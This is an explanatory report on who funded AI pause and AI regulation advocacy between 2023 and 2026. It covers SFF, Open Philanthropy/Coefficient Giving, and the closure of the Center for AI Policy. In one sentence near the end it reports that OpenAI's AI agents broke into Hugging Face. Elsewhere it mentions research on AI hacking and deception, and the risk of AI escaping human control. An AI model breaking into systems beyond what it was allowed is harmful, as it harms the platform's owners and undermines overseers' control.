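SFF's first round of 2023, worth about $20.5 million, included no group that campaigned mainly for a pause or for AI legislation. The table covers the later rounds. It shows the speculation grant where that was larger than the panel's recommendation, because that is the amount the group was due to receive.

| Recipient | Second round of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
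| PauseAI | $20,000 | – | – |
| Holly Elmore | $88,900 | – | – |
| Greg Colbourn | $30,000 | – | – |
| MIRI | – | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| **Pause or ban, share of round** | **0.7%** | **0.3%** | **4.6%** |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | – | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | – | $288,000 | – |
| Encode | – | $50,000 | $516,000 |
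| Secure AI Project | – | – | $520,000 |
| Campaign for Responsible AI | $250,000 | – | – |
| **Regulation, share of round** | **4.0%** | **10.6%** | **9.9%** |
| Whole round | $21.29 million | $19.86 million | $34.92 million |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research charity. The AI Policy Institute commissions opinion polls, and the Secure AI Project promotes safety bills. The Campaign for Responsible AI is counted under regulation only because of its name, since SFF listed the grant's purpose as general support. Other choices are also debatable, such as leaving out the Center for Humane Technology, which received $468,000 in 2025 and would increase the regulation share.

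A panel at Lightspeed Grants, rather than SFF's own advisers, recommended all three pause grants of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced Lightspeed's grants along with its own because Tallinn, the largest funder of both SFF and Lightspeed, asked it to. The two Lightspeed sums on PauseAI's donor list are evidently the $20,000 for PauseAI and the $30,000 for Colbourn, converted into euros. The three grants came to 1.4 percent of the $9.62 million that Lightspeed recommended.

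SFF's panel may have added nothing because Lightspeed decided first, and SFF's advisers took its grants into account to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. It is also unclear whether the pause groups applied to SFF that year, because SFF does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants.

The table somewhat understates the early support for pause groups. SFF's lists show speculation grants only for organizations that also received a recommendation, so they omit the ones PauseAI US won. They also omit the €9,463 that the Dutch PauseAI foundation credits to SFF. This was probably a speculation grant too, since it was worth roughly $10,000, a common size for one.

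PauseAI US does not seem to have come close to receiving an SFF grant in 2024. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists the grants that SFF calculated its advisers would have made with another $5 million or $10 million. Even with $10 million more, which would have increased the round by half, neither PauseAI US nor its fiscal sponsor, Manifold for Charity, appears among the recipients. The Center for AI Policy would have received another $90,000. SFF left out most amounts below $100,000 unless they came to at least a tenth of what the group had requested, so the list could omit a very small grant to PauseAI US, but not one large enough to rescue it.

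### MIRI's jump in 2025

All of the 2025 money for restraint went to MIRI. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the freedom track accounts for $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000, and the six main-track advisers account for the other $46,000. Two of those six, Soares and Malo Bourgon, run MIRI, and SFF has barred advisers from funding organizations where they have a conflict of interest, so only four could have supported it.

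A few advisers did fund what the others mostly passed over. The difference from 2024 was the amount of money. SFF expected the freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but it directed $14 million, more than four times its 2024 total. MIRI may also have asked for much more. New advisers probably weren't the reason, because two of the track's three, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, had also served in 2024, when the track gave MIRI $54,000.

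Of MIRI's award, $215,000 was an ordinary grant and $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, which SFF introduced that year. Under a matching pledge, Tallinn pays only if other donors do. The recipient chooses a deadline and a rate between 0.25 and 4, which is the number of dollars Tallinn gives for each outside dollar, up to the pledge's limit. MIRI chose a rate of 1 and a deadline of December 31, 2025. GovAI chose a rate of 0.25, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000.

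SFF wanted the pledges to make organizations less dependent on it. The pledges made up about a quarter of the round, and MIRI's was the largest of the 29. None of the regulation groups in the table received a pledge. If only the unconditional money counts, restraint groups received 0.6 percent of the 2025 round, about the same share as in 2023.

Applicants who accepted a pledge also got a boost in the software's evaluation, because SFF took into account the outside money they would have to raise. A pledge is much more useful to an organization with loyal donors than to a group like PauseAI US, which was applying to SFF because it did not have enough of them.

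### Did Tallinn move toward restraint?

Tallinn supplies a statement of his priorities, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023), but the advisers don't have to follow it. The grants are therefore only indirect evidence of what he wants, and they suggest an interest in AI in general more clearly than an interest in restraint. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a review of the 89 organizations recommended that year, found that 86 percent of the money went to work on AI, a larger share than in earlier years.

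His grants outside the main round are probably closer to his own preferences. In 2024 he gave about $16.6 million through a committee of himself, two SFF advisers and a few anonymous voters, which seeks out recipients and does not take applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists grants of $1 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $300,000 to the AI Policy Institute and $1.2 million to an AI safety project at HitRecord, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. None of the committee's grants that year went to a pause group.

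At least $800,000 went to prototypes of "governors", devices built into AI chips that could limit how the chips are used. A treaty to pause AI would need a way to check who is training which AI systems, so this work could help make a pause enforceable. It could equally support milder rules. By 2024 Tallinn, who has invested in AI companies, was funding a good deal of political work on AI, most of it aimed at regulation.

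### Hard to plan around

An unpopular group can get money more easily from SFF than from a conventional foundation, because it needs to convince one adviser rather than a committee and can receive a first grant within weeks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the AI Policy Institute and Encode all received substantial sums this way. SFF makes most of these "speculation grants" from a donor-advised fund, and the rules make it hard for such funds to support lobbying groups. In 2023, SFF got around those rules by sending the Action Fund's $600,000 through a sister company.

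The drawback is that grant sizes vary widely from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, the AI Policy Institute's grant rose more than elevenfold and the Action Fund's fell by half. The size of the whole round is also hard to predict. SFF estimated $5 million to $15 million for 2024 and $10 million to $20 million for 2025, but gave well over both estimates, so applicants could not have budgeted for the extra money.

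Big organizations can absorb this because they have other funders, but a group with three employees can't. Suppose such a group has one chance in three each year of finding an adviser like Chloe, who would give it $300,000. It would average $100,000 a year, but it would have a 44 percent chance of getting nothing in any given two years. SFF held two rounds in 2023 and has held one main round a year since, so a group that misses out may have to wait a year to try again.

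Speculation grants fill part of the gap, but they have become a weaker sign of enthusiasm. Over 95 percent of applicants in the 2026 round receive one, according to Granted AI, a grant directory. Applications closed on April 22, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce the main results in September. As of early December, no list of recipients appears to be public.

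## Open Philanthropy: why the largest funder held back

Tallinn's system allowed one enthusiastic adviser to fund a group that most of the others would have turned down. Open Philanthropy had no such mechanism. Its staff investigated proposals and recommended grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funded most of them. By 2024, Moskovitz and Tuna were weighing in on some decisions that staff had recently made alone. A pause group therefore had to persuade a professional grantmaker and also be a group the donors were willing to support.

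### What it funded

Open Philanthropy did pay for political work on AI between 2023 and 2025. The table lists some of the grants.

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 over two years | Think tank on AI standards, computing power and international governance |
| RAND Corporation | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 over two years | Advocacy on AI |
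| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 over two years | Policy research, education and promotion of AI issues |
| Palisade Research | $1,843,463 | Research on hacking, deception and persuasion by AI |
| SeedAI | $1,610,178 | Policy on testing AI, and technologies that reduce risk |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $552,500 and $423,500 | Research and advocacy on AI safety policy |

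These eight grants total about $27.9 million. The largest, from 2025, averages almost $5.8 million a year, about 19 times what PauseAI US spent in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists this grant in a copy of the funder's own entry.

Some of this money went to people who try to change laws. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes the recipient as an advocacy organization, and its *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* records an equal sum for a research and education organization. The two recipients look like the pairing of a lobbying group and a charity that American tax law encourages. Tax returns summarized in Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* list $2,948,728 for the advocacy organization from a separate fund under Open Philanthropy's name, which may be the same money as the $3 million. Either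 way, Open Philanthropy could pay groups that lobby, so tax law doesn't explain why it didn't fund pause groups.

The rest of the list is mostly research and testing. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI* entry, from March 2025, mentions policy approaches to evaluating AI systems. RAND's president had discretion over the gift to RAND and chose the policy center. Trevor Levin, of Open Philanthropy's AI Governance and Policy team, had recommended it.

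Open Philanthropy is not known to have made a public grant to PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI or ControlAI in these years, and PauseAI's own donor list does not include it. The closest known grant is $223,000 in June 2025 for a cybersecurity bootcamp run by Conjecture, the company that ControlAI came from. Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research* page lists this grant. Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI before MIRI campaigned for a ban. The funder does not list every grant, so it may have made a small or private one, but Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said publicly that it refused her.

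Palisade is the most interesting recipient because its research on how AI systems hack and deceive can be alarming. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* entry lists an award in June 2024 and the latest in May 2025. Michael Dickens, the donor who avoided anything Open Philanthropy had funded, put Palisade in his top five in 2024. The grantmaker who had investigated Palisade then pointed out to him that they agreed about it. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to fund people who thought AI could be catastrophic and wanted others to know it.

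### What its people said about a pause

Open Philanthropy seems never to have publicly explained why it stayed out of pause advocacy. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an older account of its approach, it said it would fund advocacy for "intermediate goals" once it believed they would improve how advanced AI turns out. Those goals could in principle include a pause. But the staff would have had to agree with a pause group's goal before funding it, while they could fund a think tank just for asking good questions.

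Staff warned outsiders against guessing why a group had been refused funding, because they turned down most of what they saw, for many reasons. Moskovitz explained the lack of detail more frankly in the discussion below *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* (2024), where he wrote that any additional information gave critics more to attack, so he would rather be less open. Open Philanthropy's silence about pause groups fits that general habit and isn't evidence of a particular secret.

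Moskovitz came closest to addressing the subject in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded on October 10, 2025. Responding to the complaint that effective altruists all want the same things, he said that those who want a pause were only "a particular subgroup" and added, "I'm not on that letter". He presumably meant FLI's open letter of March 2023, since FLI's statement on superintelligence came out twelve days after the recording. He also said that Open Philanthropy had been more measured in its rhetoric and that most of its policy efforts had not succeeded.

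Moskovitz expected very powerful AI systems soon and thought they might kill everyone. He wanted the industry to move more slowly, partly because he expected a serious accident that would set everyone back, including AI companies. He therefore shared many of the pause groups' concerns, but seems to have disagreed about what to do or who should be demanding it. He told Stratechery that he also sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers but, while running the software company Asana, hadn't had time to argue his side properly.

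### Whether a pause would work

The longest discussion of a pause by anyone at Open Philanthropy is in Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023). Karnofsky had helped build the funder and overseen its grants, but he stressed that he was giving his own views.

He wrote that the world would pause immediately if everyone shared those views. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if companies carried on as they were. His ideal pause went further than most campaigners' demands. It would stop general improvements in AI capabilities, production of the most useful chips and research that makes training more efficient, and it might last for decades, interrupted by short periods of careful progress.

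He worried about getting only part of this. A ban in some countries might send researchers to others. Loose rules might drive the most careful people out of the field while careless ones carried on. A ban on large training runs alone could be worse than it sounds, because chips and methods would keep improving in the meantime. If those improvements together made a given training budget four times as effective every year, a company that resumed after a three-year ban could jump ahead by a factor of 64 (4 × 4 × 4) all at once. Without the ban, it would have taken three smaller steps, with a chance to notice problems after each.

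Still, Karnofsky thought an American law against training runs larger than existing ones would probably be good, even without international enforcement or limits on chips, as long as the public broadly supported it. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgment. He did not object to people campaigning, and wrote in a footnote that "at least someone should be trying it", because the attempt would show how far the public could be mobilized.

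He himself worked on responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stop training or releasing models if their dangerous abilities outrun its safeguards. He liked them because people who thought the risk was small or distant could agree to them too. He accepted that governments might mistakenly think the policies were enough, and said that regulation would still be necessary and should be stricter. Campaigners who wanted to stop all progress toward human-level AI thought the policies did damage. They complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used them to make a moratorium look like the most extreme position, and that safety researchers endorsed them in public while privately wishing everyone would stop.

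Other effective altruists were more skeptical of a pause than Karnofsky was. One argued that nearly all regulation slows companies down, but that rules such as compulsory testing or a register of advanced chips also bring other benefits, which a pause alone does not. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argued against a pause. A critic answered that Belrose had treated a pause as a temporary measure by a few countries, when its advocates meant it as a stopgap on the way to international rules, which she supported. The reply was that the two measures were the same. They could be the same law when passed, but whether it did harm would depend a lot on what happened next, which neither side could know.

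Readers of *We're not ready* also disagreed about public support for a pause. One pointed to surveys suggesting that many people would back a strictly enforced global pause. Another thought this support would vanish if the pause included chips, because that would more or less dismantle companies like Nvidia and cause large losses of jobs and savings.

These doubts are serious, and they would explain why a pause was not Open Philanthropy's priority, but they explain less well why it gave nothing. Karnofsky thought someone should be trying, and a grant covering PauseAI US's whole budget for a year would have cost about $300,000, less than a thousandth of the roughly $400 million in AI safety grants that the funder listed for 2025. If Open Philanthropy had a reason to withhold even that much, it probably had to do with drawbacks other than the expense.

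### Backlash, party politics and reputation

Funding these groups could have harmed Open Philanthropy's other grantees. In *tlevin's shortform* (2024), Levin argued that people working on AI safety policy relied too much on the idea of the Overton window, the range of proposals that the public considers acceptable. According to that idea, an extreme demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. Levin thought it could just as easily make its supporters and their allies look foolish. He saw effective people in Washington pursuing small laws, which are hard to reverse once passed and make the ideal policy seem less of a leap. He knew of little systematic evidence for either view.

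There was at least one example on the other side. A commenter who was apparently on Open Philanthropy's staff praised FLI's work in the European Union, including its pause letter. The letter had started a public conversation, and the commenter thought it had helped a quieter group, The Future Society, in its talks with policymakers. Elmore hopes her own campaign will have the same effect, though this example is only one person's impression of one episode.

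Party politics also limited what Open Philanthropy funded. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its work on AI policy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said his team recommended such projects to other donors. He thought good proposals on the right were scarcer than money for them. The limit may have affected Open Philanthropy's grants to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. Open Philanthropy gave $552,500 for the think tank's advocacy, according to *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*. Then, in July 2024, it made what Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* entry calls an "exit grant". The entry gives no reason.

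Nobody at Good Ventures named pause groups as another exclusion, but the reasons Moskovitz gave for other exclusions would apply especially strongly to them. In 2024 he wrote that grants used up energy, attention and political influence as well as money, and that he had less of those to spare than money. He worried about retaliation for the couple's national political work. He had also concluded that both he and other people would hold him responsible for what grantees did.

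His example was Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019 Good Ventures funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz for that support, although he hadn't voted for Boudin, and a public clarification helped only a little. When he suggested giving a large sum to an independent organization that would choose its own grantees, his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for whatever it funded.

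Funding a protest group can take a lot of a donor's energy, because its volunteers speak in public under its name and nobody approves what they say in advance. The funder could expect questions about every arrest or angry speech, possibly years after the grant. Moskovitz never made this argument about PauseAI, but he could easily have made it, since he stopped funding research on insect welfare partly to save energy.

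Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, thought this caution had gone much too far. In 2024 he told Moskovitz that Good Ventures was in effect blacklisting certain methods and conclusions, and that it would drive away people who follow an argument wherever it leads. In a later interview, summarized by Longterm Wiki, he said that worries about reputation had constrained Open Philanthropy's grants since mid-2023. Open Philanthropy disputed his account in writing. Moskovitz objected to the word "reputation", or "PR", as too narrow for the costs he meant, but he agreed with Habryka that the cuts had been broad. He said he had tried to make more precise cuts but couldn't predict from a proposal which grants he would regret.

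### Elmore's accusation

Elmore has a simpler explanation. She thinks Open Philanthropy was protecting Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Around the end of 2025, she wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not looking into a pause as either a policy or a cause to campaign for. She had come to believe that they lied to her because they wanted Anthropic to win. She did not say what the reasons were, so readers could not judge them.

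The replies were mostly critical. One commenter suggested that people had reached different conclusions about hard questions, such as how the public would react to a pause movement and how much good safety researchers can do inside AI companies. Elmore answered that the disagreement went deeper. She said effective altruists had assumed from the start that safety work required good relations with the companies, because the companies offered jobs and status. She said they also counted a pause campaign as a failure unless it won a complete pause, while she thought a campaign of any size did good. Another commenter, who had never received money from the funder, told her that her failure to convince so many well-informed people was some evidence against her position.

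A funder could also have had doubts about PauseAI US that had nothing to do with Anthropic. In February 2024, the group protested OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. The head of the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which sought money from some of the same donors, called the protest deceptive because the work was on open-source cybersecurity tools, and some protesters had felt misled when they found out. Dickens looked into the dispute and thought it was fairly minor, but a more cautious grantmaker might have disagreed.

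The connections Elmore had in mind are real. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He disclosed this at the top of *We're not ready*, along with a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. When he left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, he gave the marriage as one reason. He wrote that he no longer had much to do with grants but people kept assuming he did, and that the funder would be better off without that confusion. He stayed on its board for the time being.

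A reader pointed out that Karnofsky might be among the ten people in the world who would lose the most money in a pause, and asked whether he would do anything about it. He replied that his wife did not plan to sell all of her shares. The decision was hers, and the shares carried important voting rights. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic himself.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He told Stratechery that he and his wife had been early donors to OpenAI and that he was an observer on Anthropic's board, which normally means attending meetings without a vote. He said he had not resolved the "super real tension" between preventing dangerous AI and backing organizations that build it.

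Loyalty is a more plausible explanation of his conduct than greed. Good Ventures has been working toward giving its money away within a limited time, so a higher share price mainly gives him more to donate. Someone who attends Anthropic's board meetings, knows its founders and hopes that a careful company at the frontier will make things safer could find a pause unattractive without thinking about his shares. These motives are hard to separate in Karnofsky's post. He said that a pause would be right if everyone agreed to it, which someone protecting Anthropic would be unlikely to volunteer, but he recommended a compromise that Anthropic had already adopted.

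The grants also don't show whether Open Philanthropy wanted to protect Anthropic or sincerely thought research, testing and moderate rules were the best options. Either motive would lead it to support those measures and not a pause.

Jaan Tallinn's giving is partial evidence that owning part of Anthropic does not stop a donor from financing its opponents. He led the company's 2021 funding round, in which Moskovitz also took part, yet his money reached PauseAI and Elmore in 2023 and, in much larger amounts, MIRI in 2025.

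The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Tallinn left those choices to panels, and the committee he sat on gave nothing to pause groups in 2024. Where the two investors were most directly involved, they funded much the same kinds of work. They differed most in how much they delegated. Tallinn lets advisers spend his money on things he might not have picked, while Moskovitz had decided he was not comfortable doing so. This difference explains the funding record at least as well as ties to Anthropic do, without assuming that anyone lied. It leaves open whether those ties made the arguments against a pause seem stronger than they were.

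### The 2024 cuts and the other funders

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving, and that it would not normally enter new ones. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was probably leaving good opportunities for others. Donors and grantees worked out most of the list themselves. It included the welfare of insects and wild animals, the possible moral status of AI systems, and much of the work of Habryka's community. Open Philanthropy added that it would now be stricter about any grant likely to take up the donors' time.

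Pause groups had never received this money, so they lost nothing directly, but they were affected through other funders. One adviser in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round estimated that organizations cut off from Good Ventures could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. In that round, these organizations had to look 1.5 to 3 times as good per dollar as those Good Ventures still supported. The adviser said SFF exceeded its target that year because of these gaps. The extra competition probably wasn't why PauseAI US didn't get a grant, because even a much larger round would have left it out.

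Open Philanthropy's earlier decision not to support Lightspeed Grants, the source of the 2023 pause grants, may have mattered more. Habryka had helped create Lightspeed and hoped to turn it into a service that other rich donors could use. He asked Open Philanthropy to help with the running costs, not for money to give away, and after about six months it told him it would fund only LessWrong. Habryka said this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed. He also said that Open Philanthropy staff had for years discouraged him from working on SFF.

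So the largest funder declined to support pause groups and also helped end the one grant program that had selected them in 2023. There is no sign that it intended this. Habryka said it wasn't crazy to think that Tallinn should pay for Lightspeed, and Moskovitz wrote that he regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. He too wanted more funders, and after FTX and its fund collapsed, he no longer believed that others would appear by themselves.

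Open Philanthropy then began to recruit and advise donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. In October 2025 it published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. That month it also announced that Good Ventures had become willing to consider, case by case, work on the moral status of AI and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy, but the announcement did not mention a pause.

### Coefficient Giving in 2026

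Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, while taking on more work for other donors. Its AI teams soon stood to receive more money than they could easily spend. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 call for applicants to those teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving that spring guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were choosing such grants full-time. He expected them to direct over $1 billion in 2026, and had seen good proposals fail because nobody had time to examine them.

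He also confirmed that grantmakers still sometimes cannot fund what they think is good because the donors have firm preferences against it. This had not troubled him much, but he knew others who had found it a bigger problem.

Coefficient Giving responded by looking for founders as well as proposals. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from December 1, 2025, Muehlhauser wrote that most useful activities had no serious project behind them, mainly because nobody had sent funders a promising application. One of his examples was policy advocacy in important countries that other groups had neglected. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had a larger version, *Project Tailwind*, which invites people to start ambitious organizations. Its home page introduces this invitation with a warning that the world is not ready for transformative AI. Karnofsky had used almost the same words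 as a title three years earlier, but to introduce a discussion of a pause.

Coefficient Giving's stance on restraint does not appear to have changed since it took its new name. No grant to a pause or ban group has come to light in that time. Someone could presumably propose a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Coefficient Giving has not said it would welcome one.

The source of the new money could make a change harder. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he says is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which would let employees and early investors sell their shares.

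Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. If the companies lost value, there would be less money for the people who check on them. She gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

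This problem is worse for restraint advocacy, because its success would probably cause the loss. If donors gave in proportion to their wealth, a pause that halved the value of Anthropic and OpenAI would reduce Berger's $40 billion to about $20 billion. A donor who thinks a pause would prevent extinction should readily accept that loss. One who is unsure has a legitimate reason to hesitate, since the lost money could have paid for other safety work. Outsiders would find it hard to tell that hesitation from self-interest, so Elmore's complaint about one funder could then apply to dozens.

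Shareholders can reduce the conflict by selling early. OpenAI has let people sell shares every year or two. After reading a 2024 article on gaps in AI safety funding, one shareholder sold $200,000 more than planned to give the money away quickly.

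## The Center for AI Policy: a lobbying group that ran out of money

Open Philanthropy also turned down the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that spent two years urging Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. CAIP closed in 2025 because it could no longer pay its staff. It did not ask for a pause or hold street protests, and its lobbyists had worked on Capitol Hill. Its failure to get funding suggests that funders objected to more than pauses and protests.

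### From a stop button to an audit law

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. By August, Thomas Larsen was its chief executive and Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, was its legislative director. In its launch announcement, CAIP said its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of Lightspeed grants does not include CAIP by name. It does include $250,000 for a "Campaign for Responsible AI", which may be the same group, though this is unconfirmed.

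The founders wanted to build a "stop button for AI" inside the government. A new federal authority would license advanced systems, track the hardware and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. They thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe development for several years, a view close to PauseAI's. But CAIP's law would let training continue under license and give officials the means to stop it later, whereas a pause would stop it immediately.

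CAIP published a full bill on April 9, 2024. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) says the bill includes permits, hardware monitoring, liability reform, a dedicated office and emergency powers. No member of Congress had agreed to sponsor it, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). One critic of the emergency powers said they could last six months. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months without the president's approval.

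Green-Lowe had taken over as executive director by then. Larsen (2023) still used that title in a comment to a federal advisory committee the previous October. In April 2025 CAIP revised the bill to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Green-Lowe described its main provisions:

- Developers of the most advanced systems would have to undergo private audits. A small federal office could block a release if it was not satisfied with the audit.
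- The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and verify who their customers were. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter.
- Companies that jointly caused a catastrophe would share liability, and groups of victims could sue over damage of at least $1 billion.
- Officials could act at once against an AI system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

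Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if anyone could enact and enforce one. But he said that when CAIP raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, it got blank stares and the meeting soon ended, whereas staff invited CAIP back when it talked about audits. He also argued that the bill would make a later pause possible. The government had no list of the country's data centers and few people who could analyze one, so it would need at least several months before it could order any company to stop.

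His account of the blank stares is probably accurate for his own meetings, but it doesn't prove that a pause was impossible to discuss. PauseAI US, which asks for a treaty, reported more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers by 2025.

### What 406 meetings achieved

By May 2025, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe said the group met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. That is about 50 meetings a quarter, so he must have meant a core group of staffers, not all 535 members' offices. CAIP also held eight briefings in Congress that reached more than 150 staffers, on subjects from education to cybersecurity. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks.

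The Center's best evidence of influence is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. One edit strengthened a safety office, and another protected safety officials' financial independence. Green-Lowe would not name the congressional offices because doing so would have broken Washington etiquette, so donors couldn't verify the claim. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very few bills.

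CAIP also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. One would have spent $5 million on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which terrorists could use to make a weapon. CAIP was its only listed endorser, and Green-Lowe thought it "pretty insane" that nobody else had come forward. CAIP endorsed two candidates for Congress. One, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later sent AI companies a letter about their security promises that echoed CAIP's candidate questionnaire.

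A researcher who had worked at CAIP wrote afterwards that the staff did not really know what impact they had had. This was partly because of the group's strategy. Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to act until public pressure grew or an AI disaster forced it to, and he wanted trusted advisers and a finished bill to be ready when that happened. He believed safety advocates had wasted such an opening in the spring of 2023 because they had neither. Until the next opening comes, a group's record of meetings may not show whether it will have any influence.

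Green-Lowe has said that CAIP cost its donors about $2 million, or roughly $4,900 per meeting if the meetings were all it produced. By comparison, Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024.

### Thirty days

Raising money had been easy in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after one half-hour video call. Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit each new employee, but only about an hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. Then the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $288,000 for CAIP in its 2024 round. The main panel of six advisers accounted for $185,000 of this, and gave nothing to Encode or the AI Policy Institute that year.

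CAIP reached its full size of ten employees in January 2025. It now needed at least $133,000 a month, so SFF's grant would have lasted about two months. Its income then fell by more than half. In May, Green-Lowe announced that CAIP had about $150,000 left and would have to close unless it raised more within 30 days.

He listed five possible sources, but most would have paid too late. The Future of Life Institute would announce its grants in June, SFF would probably pay in September or October, and the Siegel Foundation would pay near the end of the year, if at all. A private donor had promised money for a new sister charity that was still waiting for the tax authorities' approval. The fifth was an appeal on Manifund for a project on chemical and biological risks.

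Eight others had already refused:

- Open Philanthropy
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors
- Macroscopic Ventures
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants
- Manifund
- MIRI
- Scott Alexander
- JueYan Zhang

Green-Lowe didn't think he could shrink the organization. CAIP had two lobbyists to cover Congress and its roughly 250 committees and subcommittees, and they needed support from policy experts, organizers and a press officer. When CAIP had tried to do without some of these roles, congressional staff asked whom it represented and it had no good answer. It got weak candidates when it offered lower salaries. His reasoning makes sense if a group has to cover all of Congress, but PauseAI US had one lobbyist, who concentrated on the committees that deal with technology.

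CAIP had no base of small donors. Green-Lowe had thought public fundraising was unlikely to work and tried it only when institutions stopped giving. He later conceded that CAIP should perhaps have posted earlier on the forums where effective altruists discuss their donations.

The appeal failed. Kraus announced in CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that CAIP was closing for lack of money. In CAIP's last normal week, the staff finished an estimate of what their model law would cost the government and companies. CAIP kept its website and legal existence in case more money came in, and the staff compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

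### CAIP's own mistakes

The former researcher began his review believing that funders opposed advocacy in general. People who knew the funders persuaded him that CAIP's own faults had mattered more than he thought. The group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. A reorganization fixed only part of this. The staff also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. He thought any funder could reasonably count that against CAIP.

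Green-Lowe gave a narrower explanation, writing that Larsen had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had relied on this far too heavily. A founder's departure is poor evidence about the quality of the people who replaced him, though a founder does know an organization better than any outsider, and a funder with no contacts in Washington has little else to go on. By 2025 CAIP's government relations team had three people, each with at least ten years' experience of Capitol Hill.

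The eight refusals were probably not independent, which makes them weaker evidence that something was wrong with CAIP. Some donors told Green-Lowe they had heard from others that CAIP was not a good use of money. One SFF adviser wrote that he was not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. If each funder had an even chance of rejecting a sound organization, all eight would reject it only once in 256 times if they decided independently, but half the time if seven simply copied the first.

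The funders also had nearly opposite complaints, and it would have been hard for CAIP to satisfy both at once. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it thought highly of the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund feared that CAIP would trade honesty for influence, and thought it was publicly mixing up unreliable AI with AI that wipes out humanity. Green-Lowe showed him three recent articles in which CAIP had been blunt about extinction, but got no direct response.

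### A high bar for lobbying

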